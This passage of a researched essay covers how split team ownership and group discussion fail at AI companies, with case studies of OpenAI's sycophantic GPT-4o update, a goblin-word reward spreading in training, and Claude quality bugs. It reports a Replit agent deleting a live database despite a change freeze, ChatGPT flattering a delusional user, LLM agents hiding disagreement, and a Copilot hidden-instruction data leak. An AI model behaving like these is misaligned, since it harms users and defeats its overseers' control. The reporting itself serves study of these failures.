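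Suppose a firm earns 5 with an old database and an old chatbot, 4 if it updates only one of them, and 8 if it updates both. The firm can get stuck with the old systems because neither department will update its own system first, although both would gain from updating together.

Departments can also make what Rivkin and Siggelkow call "mutually destructive improvement efforts". Suppose the product and reliability teams can each make a change that improves their own metric by 2 and worsens the other team's by 3. If both go ahead, each metric ends up 1 point worse than it started. But neither team wants to reverse its change alone, because its own metric would fall by another 2. Rewarding both teams for the combined result would remove the incentive to make these changes, because each one lowers the total by 1. Joint testing wouldn't solve the problem, since both teams may already know what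 their changes do.

Adding a senior manager to coordinate the departments may not be enough. Rivkin and Siggelkow note that managers may filter the information they send up the hierarchy to promote their own department's interests. A release committee that relies on each team's summary has the same problem.

Their simulation suggests that firms can benefit from seemingly unnecessary overlap between departments, which Toyota deliberately keeps when it develops vehicles. It also suggests that a firm may do well to start with independent units and integrate them later, as the broker Schwab did with online trading. These results concern finding a profitable strategy. A bad combination in the simulation only earns a low payoff, whereas a company that experiments on real users may injure someone before it finds a better combination. The simulation also doesn't test whether overlapping teams are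 more likely to notice a hazard.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that checking each part of a complex system can't establish that the whole is safe. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," she told the trade magazine Control. She attributes these accidents to the system's design and to interactions between its parts. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) criticizes traditional methods for focusing on failures and simple chains of cause and effect, which leaves them poorly suited to software errors, complex human decisions and organizational problems.

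Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts identify the constraints that the system's behavior must satisfy and ask what enforces them. MIT lecture slides on STAMP describe safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how the system's parts interact, including people and social factors. They also warn that organizations drift toward accidents under pressure to cut costs and raise productivity.

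For the pharmacy chatbot, one constraint would be "never tell a patient a dose that the doctor has since changed". Each team's change could have received a certificate, but no certificate would have covered the constraint, which depended on all three changes. An analyst who started from the constraint and asked which team enforced it would have found that none did.

One objection is that this kind of analysis takes a lot of work and has no obvious place to stop. As with simultaneous product changes, the combinations soon become too numerous to check. If people and organizations count as parts, the system could include the doctor who changes the dose, the patient who misreads the answer and the bonus that encouraged someone to remove the warning.

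*A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) takes the opposite view on cost and describes systems-based methods as "orders of magnitude less expensive". Leveson is the approach's leading advocate, so the claim needs support from independent comparisons. To limit the analysis, a company could start with a short list of unacceptable outcomes and stop once it knows who enforces the constraints against each one. This keeps the work manageable but covers only harms that someone has thought of. Microsoft rarely found interactions between tests of ordinary product metrics, so the analysis makes most sense for severe harms.

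### Scoring teams that build AI agents

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) applies similar concerns to teams that mainly build AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with little human approval. It sorts the possible failures into six groups and matches each group to a public incident.

| Kind of failure | Public incident |
|---|---|
| Security | A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let attackers use hidden instructions to extract a user's data |
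| Privacy | A ChatGPT bug exposed other users' chat titles and some payment details |
| Autonomy | A Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes |
| Unannounced change | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved differently in June 2023 than they had in March |
| Ownership | Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had invented a refund policy, was a separate legal entity |
| Boundary between teams | Australia's Robodebt scheme treated estimates of people's income as their actual income |

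Iyer's main addition is the boundary group, which covers cases where one team's system treats another team's uncertain output as exact.

Iyer scores how well a team could handle each failure, with 0 to 2 points each for detecting it, containing it and escalating it to someone responsible. A total of 2 or less counts as low. In one scenario, a team updates its model and the outputs become more variable, although their average and format stay the same. Another team's software uses these outputs and expects exact values. No alarm goes off, so detection scores 0. The first team can undo the update once someone finds the cause, so containment scores 1. Neither team owns the problem, so escalation scores 0, for a total of 1.

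Conventional software teams had no low scores in their four applicable scenarios. Teams that mixed conventional software with AI had none in nine, and agent-building teams had five in fifteen.

These synthetic scores are calculated from Iyer's descriptions of typical teams, so they are weak evidence about real companies. Iyer assumes that agent-building teams have no named owner for what each tool is supposed to do, the chains of actions that agents take, or the boundaries between teams. Iyer shows that adding those owners removes all five low scores, so the result follows largely from the assumption. Iyer also altered the model at random thousands of times, and the main results usually held, but this doesn't test whether real teams lack those owners.

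There is little direct evidence for the assumption. Iyer chose the incidents to illustrate the categories and consulted three engineering managers, only one of whom had a team that built autonomous agents. The managers recognized the framework's items in 90 of 94 ratings, but a manager can find a failure plausible without working at a company where nobody is responsible for it.

Even so, the framework describes one problem clearly. A team reports a strange input to the team that produced it, which finds that the output was within its stated limits. Both teams have followed their own rules, and no one else is responsible for handling the report. Iyer recommends a named owner for the boundary, with the authority to coordinate a repair on both sides.

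### Separate owners and the work between them

Together, the models suggest that a company should give separate owners to goals that would otherwise be neglected, and make someone responsible for how those owners' work interacts. Merging the teams may solve the coordination problem but bring back the incentive problem. If safety engineers join a research group with large bonuses for releases, the first model predicts that they will shift their hours to releases. If the teams stay separate and only share a dashboard, they may see the harm they do to each other but still have no reason to stop.

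McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* recommends that companies pursuing both profit and social benefit integrate the work when one activity produces both, and use specialized units when the two come from separate activities that need different skills. An AI company could apply this by leaving jailbreak tests to safety specialists and having safety and product staff jointly design how a chatbot answers questions about medicines.

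Coordination is also hard to measure, because a conflict resolved before launch has little effect on any team's metrics. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning therefore applies to the coordinator as well. If a company adds coordination to the duties of a product manager who has a launch bonus, it will probably be the first task the manager cuts back.

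## Experiments on groups whose members hold different information

Teams can fail to combine what they know even when their incentives don't compete. Psychologists have given groups of volunteers a common goal, divided the facts they needed among the members, and found that most groups still chose badly after discussion. Missing information can't explain these failures, because the experimenters made sure that each group collectively had the facts it needed.

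### A student election with divided facts

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) begins with an example in which three people have to choose between options A and B. Seven facts favor A and four favor B, all equally convincing, so anyone who knew all eleven would choose A. But suppose the three people know the following.

| | Facts everyone knows | Facts only one member knows | Total |
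|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1 for A, 4 for B | 2 for A | 3 for A, 4 for B |
| Second member | 1 for A, 4 for B | 2 for A | 3 for A, 4 for B |
| Third member | 1 for A, 4 for B | 2 for A | 3 for A, 4 for B |
| Whole group | 1 for A, 4 for B | 6 for A | 7 for A, 4 for B |

All three start out preferring B, and none of them can see the case for A on their own. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The three could be the heads of safety, reliability and product, deciding whether to delay a launch (A) or go ahead (B), each with two worries that the others haven't heard.

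In the experiment, students read 16-item profiles of three candidates for student president, then met in groups of four to pick one. Candidate A had eight positive items and four negative ones, and the other two candidates had four of each. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In the others, each student read only ten items about each candidate, including all four of A's negatives but just two of A's eight positives. Together the four students still had every item, and the instructions warned them that other members might have different information.

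When every member had read all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When the facts were divided among members, only 18% of 38 groups did. Discussion did not move students toward A, the right choice. About 23% of the students with divided facts preferred A before they talked, and about 19% did afterward. The seven groups with divided facts that chose A had all, by chance, started with at least two members who preferred it.

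Stasser and Titus arranged for some groups to begin split between B and C, expecting the disagreement to bring out more facts, but those groups chose A only 12% of the time.

They attribute the failure to two biases. People tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. The second bias can occur without any bad motive. Suppose each member of the group in the table independently mentions 30% of the facts they know. A fact that all three know then has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. On average the group hears 2.5 facts for A and 2.6 for B, so the discussion still slightly favors B, the wrong option. If members mention half of what they know, the averages become 3.9 for A and 3.5 for B, and the discussion favors A.

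### What helped groups and what didn't

The meta-analysis *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. They also mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by two standard deviations.

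Groups decided better when they brought out more of their unshared facts. How much of the conversation those facts took up mattered less, and whether members met in person or by computer made no difference. The problem seemed to get worse as groups grew, although most of the groups had three or four members. *Process gains in group decision making* likewise identifies the main obstacle in group discussion as pooling too little information overall, rather than a bias toward shared facts. On this evidence, a release meeting can spend most of its hour on familiar topics as long as each team also reports its unusual observations.

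Paying groups for the right choice doesn't seem to help them find a hidden profile. It didn't help in the experiment that Lightle, Kagel and Arkes report in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*. Rewarding several teams for their combined result may stop them from harming each other's metrics, but it won't make an engineer mention a log entry they think is unimportant.

Two other conditions look more promising. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery, and those who believed they had enough evidence to solve it did better with divided clues than those who thought they could only make a judgment. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale compared groups of strangers with groups that included acquaintances. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but those with acquaintances did best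 when important clues were divided.

### Facts that come up and change nothing

A group can also fail after its members have shared every fact. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave participants partial information about a hiring decision and then had them read the record of a discussion that included all the facts. Participants gave more weight to facts that fit the preference they had already formed, and they hardly ever found the best choice. Later experiments suggested that almost half of groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged everything and coordinated perfectly.

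A group can therefore fail in two ways: a fact may never come up, or it may come up and get no weight. The two failures would leave different records at a company. In the example of the pharmacy chatbot and its outdated doses, if the reliability team never mentioned the saved copies at the release meeting, the minutes would contain nothing about them. If the team mentioned them but the head of product had already decided to launch, the minutes might include one line about the copies, followed by approval.

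That second record looks the same as a record of a risk that leaders knowingly accepted, unless the minutes also give a reason for tolerating the errors. The remedy also depends on which of the two failures occurred. A rule that makes people pass on information, like a hospital handover protocol, can ensure that a fact comes up but not that anyone gives it weight.

### Silence about an open secret

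In hidden-profile experiments, people readily discuss what everyone knows. But *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) proposes that employees are less willing to report a problem to a manager when they believe their colleagues also know about it. The name comes from the finding that a witness to an emergency may be less likely to help when other witnesses are present.

Maryland Smith Research (2019) summarizes three studies that provide the evidence. The first surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company and found that people were less willing to speak up about problems they saw as open secrets. The second was an experiment with 163 undergraduates, and in the third, 440 working adults responded to a scenario. The effect persisted in all three after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they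 thought it would make a difference. A company could therefore address both of these usual explanations for silence at work and still have the problem. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where employees get on well with their managers, because it's then easy to assume that someone else has already spoken up.

The company survey is correlational, and the problems everyone knows about may differ from other problems in ways the survey didn't capture. The experiments are better evidence of cause, but participants face no real consequences for how they respond to a scenario.

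Even if each employee is less likely to report a problem when others know of it too, the manager may not necessarily be less likely to hear about it. Suppose an employee who alone knows of a problem would report it 60% of the time, while each of four employees who all know of it would report it only 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of the four reports it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so the manager is almost as likely to hear about it as when only one employee knew. If employees' willingness to report fell by less, the manager would be more likely to hear about the problem when four employees knew than when one did.

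This is a reason to doubt that a shared dashboard is enough for metric teams. If three teams can see the same bad figure, each may assume that another has reported it. Naming one person to report it would remove that assumption.

### Language models with divided facts

AI companies use language models as judges, so it matters whether groups of models pool evidence better than people do. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks they built. When the facts were divided among a group of models, the group was right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts.

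The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks. Discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people with full information reached 60.4%. Groups of GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8% to 23.3% accuracy, compared with 73.3% with full information. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) also compared people and models, using a logic puzzle, and found that human groups almost always brought up an answer that only one member had picked, whereas groups of models often did not.

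Groups of GPT-4.1 copies failed mainly because some facts never came up in discussion. On 18 tasks, requiring every copy to disclose everything it knew at the start raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%. A less strict procedure reached 80%. It required each copy to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, then summarize the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

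Newer models have the same weakness. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tested 12 models, including DeepSeek-v4-Pro, on HiddenBench. Average accuracy was 26% when the models took turns and 83% when a program with fixed rules decided what to ask next and which model to ask. The program's most valuable move was asking a model that had said little for the facts that would best separate the options.

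Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, separately measured how often a group shared enough evidence to settle the answer and how often it then answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, did better on the first measure. Newer models that reason before answering did better on the second, but they tended to share the facts that supported their own answers.

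They also derive a condition for when discussion can rescue a group that starts with a wrong majority:

c < γ / (γ + a).

Here c is how often a model states the majority's answer when it privately disagrees, a is how often it then adopts that answer as its own, and γ is the net rate at which models that hear dissent move toward the right answer. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the group can recover only if models hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. Groups further above their threshold gained less from discussion on three of four sets of tasks, with no clear pattern on the fourth. Telling models to value the team's cohesion made them hide their disagreement more often.

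Experimenters design hidden profiles so that the unshared facts point to the right answer. Their results therefore don't show that a group should favor whatever only one member knows. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, varied who held the helpful facts and who held the misleading ones. When they did, a summary that prioritized the least widely known facts led one model to the right answer 64.0% of the time, no better than a random selection of facts (64.5%). The models also gave extra weight to facts labeled as coming from several members. In a standard hidden profile, removing those labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. A release committee should hear a lone objection and judge it on its content, without treating its rarity as a sign that it is right or wrong.

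### When teams exchange only their scores

Teams may also share their conclusions without the facts behind them. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match whichever type it knows, so exchanging those figures reveals nothing. Exchanging the connector types settles the question. In a test with 60 product orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer for 44, while sharing the underlying specifications gave it for all 60.

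The pharmacy chatbot case has the same structure, since only someone who matched the reliability team's logs with the product team's could have identified the affected patients. Combining probabilities worked for the three warning signs because they were independent of each other, given whether the fault existed. When the danger comes from a particular combination of facts, teams have to share the facts as well as their probabilities.

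### From the laboratory to a release meeting

The percentages in these experiments don't estimate how often release meetings fail, because experimenters arrange the facts so that the shared ones mislead, and nobody knows how often that happens at a company. Stasser and Titus also define the best candidate as the one with the most favorable information, but a single fact about patient safety could outweigh a dozen about convenience.

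Companies have some advantages over the groups in these experiments. Their staff often know each other, which helped in the murder-mystery experiment, and usually know who the specialist on a subject is. They can also consult documents over days or weeks instead of relying on memory.

Other differences make the task harder for employees. The students had no rank, budget or promotion at stake, and mentioning a bad fact about a candidate didn't delay anyone's project. An employee may have good reason to keep quiet, so the experiments probably understate how much information people withhold at work. The students also knew they were making one decision together. The pharmacy's three teams thought they were making three separate improvements, and they may never have had a meeting where anyone could have mentioned the missing fact.

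## Company reports on product updates that made models worse

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, even though some testers had raised doubts during the release process. OpenAI's account of the episode and two accounts from Anthropic about Claude show in unusual detail how companies test changes to a chatbot.

### The reviews before the GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, and it reached all ChatGPT users the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites, among other public examples, a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for speaking so clearly.

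OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. To make an update, its engineers often test many small training changes separately, combine them, and then evaluate the combined model in several ways. The pharmacy's three teams never evaluated their changes together.

| Review | What it examined | Role in a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Evidence of how useful the model would be |
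| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across in conversation | Experienced model designers gave their impressions |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe dangers such as cyberattacks, and testers' attempts to provoke harmful behavior | Part of the safety review for the most advanced models |
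| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Evidence of what users liked |

Sycophancy didn't clearly belong to any of these. Most of the blocking tests covered deliberate misuse, but sycophancy could harm people who weren't trying to misuse the model. It was also a matter of personality, but OpenAI treated its personality tests as a guide to usefulness. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't part of the release process.

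### How training came to favor flattery

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

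A simplified example shows how that can happen. Say the training compares a frank answer with a flattering one, using

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback,

where w is the weight on user feedback. The frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while the flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins as long as w is below one-third. Now suppose two teams each add a signal that rates answers the way users do, with a weight of 0.2. Either addition alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.74 to 0.66. Both together bring w to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. This needs no interaction term like the one in the combined-effects formula, since two modest additions are enough to cross the threshold.

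OpenAI suspected that the feedback signal, changes to ChatGPT's memory and the use of fresher data had together made the model more sycophantic, though each had looked beneficial individually. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI gave a simpler explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week. The company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention a combination of changes. If the feedback signal was enough to cause the problem by itself, a good test of that one change should have caught it, and the case is weaker evidence that testing changes separately is dangerous.

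Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, gives a plausible reason why user feedback could have had so much influence. When training uses several rewards, the model tends to improve on whichever is easiest to raise, and the thumbs-up signal was probably easy. Lambert also cites AI researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. Lambert's explanation is an informed guess based on OpenAI's public description of its method.

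Another incident provides firmer evidence that a reward can affect behavior outside the feature it was meant for. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training reward for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest. The reward tended to favor answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. As training went on, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers that didn't use the Nerdy personality.

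OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because later training reused answers that the reward had favored. A team that tested the reward only on Nerdy conversations would have missed the spread. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include such words in a check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, but the increase didn't look especially alarming. By the time the company found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

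### The launch decision and the rollback

Before the GPT-4o launch, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's subjective impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert estimates that the company had hundreds of measurements, and argues that researchers and engineers are strongly inclined to trust what they can measure. This resembles the experiments in which people heard every fact but gave little weight to those that didn't fit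 their preference.

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What the New York Times reporting adds

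*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account than the company's, based on The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts differ in several ways that matter for deciding who knew what.

According to their report, by April 2025 the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had come to treat how often people returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure. Engineers had narrowed many candidate updates down to a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the responses of a candidate called HH and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI's account of the launch mentioned only "usage patterns" among the things it looked at in these tests.

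The testers' warning also seems to have been clearer than OpenAI suggested. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and found that it too readily prolonged conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this as a sycophancy problem.

Both accounts could be literally true if the testers' formal comments described tone and the word "sycophancy" came up only in the Slack channel. Even so, a warning about sycophancy should be much harder to dismiss than a vague feeling that a model is off, because the company tells its models to avoid sycophancy in the Model Spec, its published description of how they should act. Many of the employees who spoke to the reporters did so anonymously, and without the messages it's hard to tell how specific the warning was or who read it.

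The rollback also looks less complete in this account. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that it said had more balanced responses. Yet chief executive Sam Altman wrote publicly that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's improvements in math, science and coding by going back further. The decision to return to GG is better evidence than the original launch that OpenAI knowingly accepted a risk, because by then the whole company knew about the problem.

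Other warnings had come earlier. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, and Altman asked several senior staff to look into them. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Staff had debated the risks of emotional dependence in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, told the reporters that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

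In the fall of 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use the chatbot daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused the problems, since people who are already lonely or distressed may turn to the chatbot more often. Still, the results should have raised doubts about whether it was good news that more users were returning each day. One group was counting frequent use as a success while another was finding that the heaviest users were doing worst, which is the clearest sign of an aggregation failure in this case. The reporting doesn't establish whether the people who chose HH had seen the study's results.

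The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting severe harm. OpenAI later estimated, from conversations after its August release of GPT-5, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. As a rough guide, a test with 50,000 people in each group would include about 35 such users per group. If the new version raised that number by half, to about 52, the difference would still fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if someone had checked every conversation for signs of distress. Nobody checked them all, and if a user in a delusional conversation clicked thumbs-up and came back the next day, the update's test results would have improved.

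### The reform OpenAI announced

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, and would block one on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to

- add sycophancy tests to the release process,
- give more weight to hands-on testing,
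- let volunteers try some updates first, and
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's commitment to block launches on qualitative evidence addresses the main weakness in the April decision, when testers raised concerns but had no authority to stop the launch. But OpenAI didn't say who could block a launch or how serious a tester's concern would have to be. Those details matter most when all the metrics look good and one team still has concerns. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

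In August, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. But the pressure to raise usage continued. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A tester who thinks the model is too flattering may have only a few examples and an opinion to set against a product team's numerical goal and deadline.

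### How much separate ownership explains at OpenAI

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, which gives some support to the explanation that nobody measured the risk. But the company knew how to measure sycophancy, or could easily have learned, and hadn't yet made the measurement part of its release process. Georgetown Law lists two public datasets for measuring sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022. OpenAI was already working on its own evaluation.

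It is harder to say whether leaders knowingly accepted the risk. They knew of the testers' doubts but may not have understood how bad the flattery was. Lambert argues that the launch was an error in training and evaluation, not a deliberate attempt to hook users, and says the people who train model behavior at leading labs aren't thinking about user retention. That is useful evidence of those people's intentions, but they may have different concerns from the people who choose which version to release. Lambert was also writing six months before the Times reported on the daily-return metric.

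Separate ownership explains why the research on emotional reliance stayed outside the release process and why the Model Behavior team could only advise, but not why the decision-makers discounted a warning they had received. A single group with the same evidence might have made the same choice if it cared mainly about user preference and whether users came back each day. To change the outcome, OpenAI probably needed to let the testers stop the launch, or hold the people who approved it accountable for harm to users as well as for growth.

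Internal records could settle some of this. Georgetown Law asked what OpenAI had known before April 25 and who had authorized the release. In June 2026, state investigators demanded records on sycophancy and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Eight states sued OpenAI that October, alleging that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and then abused users' trust, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that it focuses on product safety and has built industry-leading protections for different age groups.

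### Three faults on Claude's servers

In the summer of 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run its models, and the problems did not involve a disputed launch. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the faults in detail.

| Fault | What went wrong | Reach |
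|---|---|---|
| Routing | An error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, sent requests to the wrong servers | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips caused errors as the model generated text | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on August 25–28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2 |
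| Compiler bug | A hidden bug affected the step that shortlists the likeliest next pieces of text | Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some users got answers with odd characters or broken code. Others simply got worse answers.

Ordinary service monitoring could easily miss these faults. A request sent to the wrong server may still get a prompt answer, so it counts as a success in availability and latency metrics.

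Anthropic's evaluations measured quality but missed the decline. In a passage that the software developer Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company attributed this partly to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to see in an average. If it affected 1% of requests and cut their success rate from 90% to 60%, the overall rate would fall only to 89.7%. On a test of 1,000 tasks, chance alone typically moves the result by about a percentage point. When the fault affected 16% of requests, the same cut would have lowered the overall rate to 85.2%. The test would probably have caught that, but only if it ran on the live servers while the fault was that common.

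Anthropic's privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Teams usually lack information because other teams neglect to share it, but Anthropic had a good reason for this restriction, and merging the teams wouldn't have removed it.

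Users provided the evidence missing from Anthropic's own checks. By late August, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one Sonnet 4 fault from August 5, about four weeks before the company opened the incident. In the log, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. It also said the Sonnet 4 fault affected "a small percentage" of requests, which may be fair as an average over the month but gives little sense of the peak on August 31.

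The complaints were hard to interpret because the faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims to give users the same quality on all three. A group that sorted the complaints by model, date and type of server might have found the faults sooner. But Anthropic's explanation doesn't show that separate teams had the necessary information and failed to combine it. On the available evidence, the company more likely missed the faults at first because nobody measured the quality of live answers sensitively enough. Poor coordination may have contributed to the delay in finding them.

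There is little evidence that leaders knowingly accepted the faults. Some users suspected Anthropic of weakening Claude to save computing power, but the company said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The details of the bugs are consistent with that denial, though outsiders can't fully check it.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating user feedback without compromising privacy. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noted that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results and wasn't a proper automated test. He criticized Anthropic for planning to rely even more on broad evaluations when its routine checks could have included a small test of the faulty component.

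### Three changes to Claude Code

Users complained about quality again in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune covered the complaints in mid-April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed to freeze. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company explained the change within the product and let people switch back, but most kept the new default, and many complained that Claude seemed less capable. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7.

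On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The change was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits sooner. It fixed the bug on April 10.

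On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in final answers unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints, staff ran a broader set of evaluations while removing individual lines from the prompt, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

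Because the three changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also reports that symptoms varied widely with when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Between March 26 and April 7, a complaint that Claude had become less intelligent could have resulted from the lower default effort, the deleted reasoning or both. OpenAI's team for Codex, its own programming tool, had faced a similar problem the previous autumn. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the team had found no single large fault and that the more likely cause was a combination of smaller problems and gradual shifts in behavior.

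The three Claude Code changes had different explanations. Before making the first, Anthropic measured a small loss of intelligence and decided that the extra speed was worth it, but it misjudged what users wanted. The company also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the model itself, but Anthropic deliberately chose a default setting that gave many users less capable answers.

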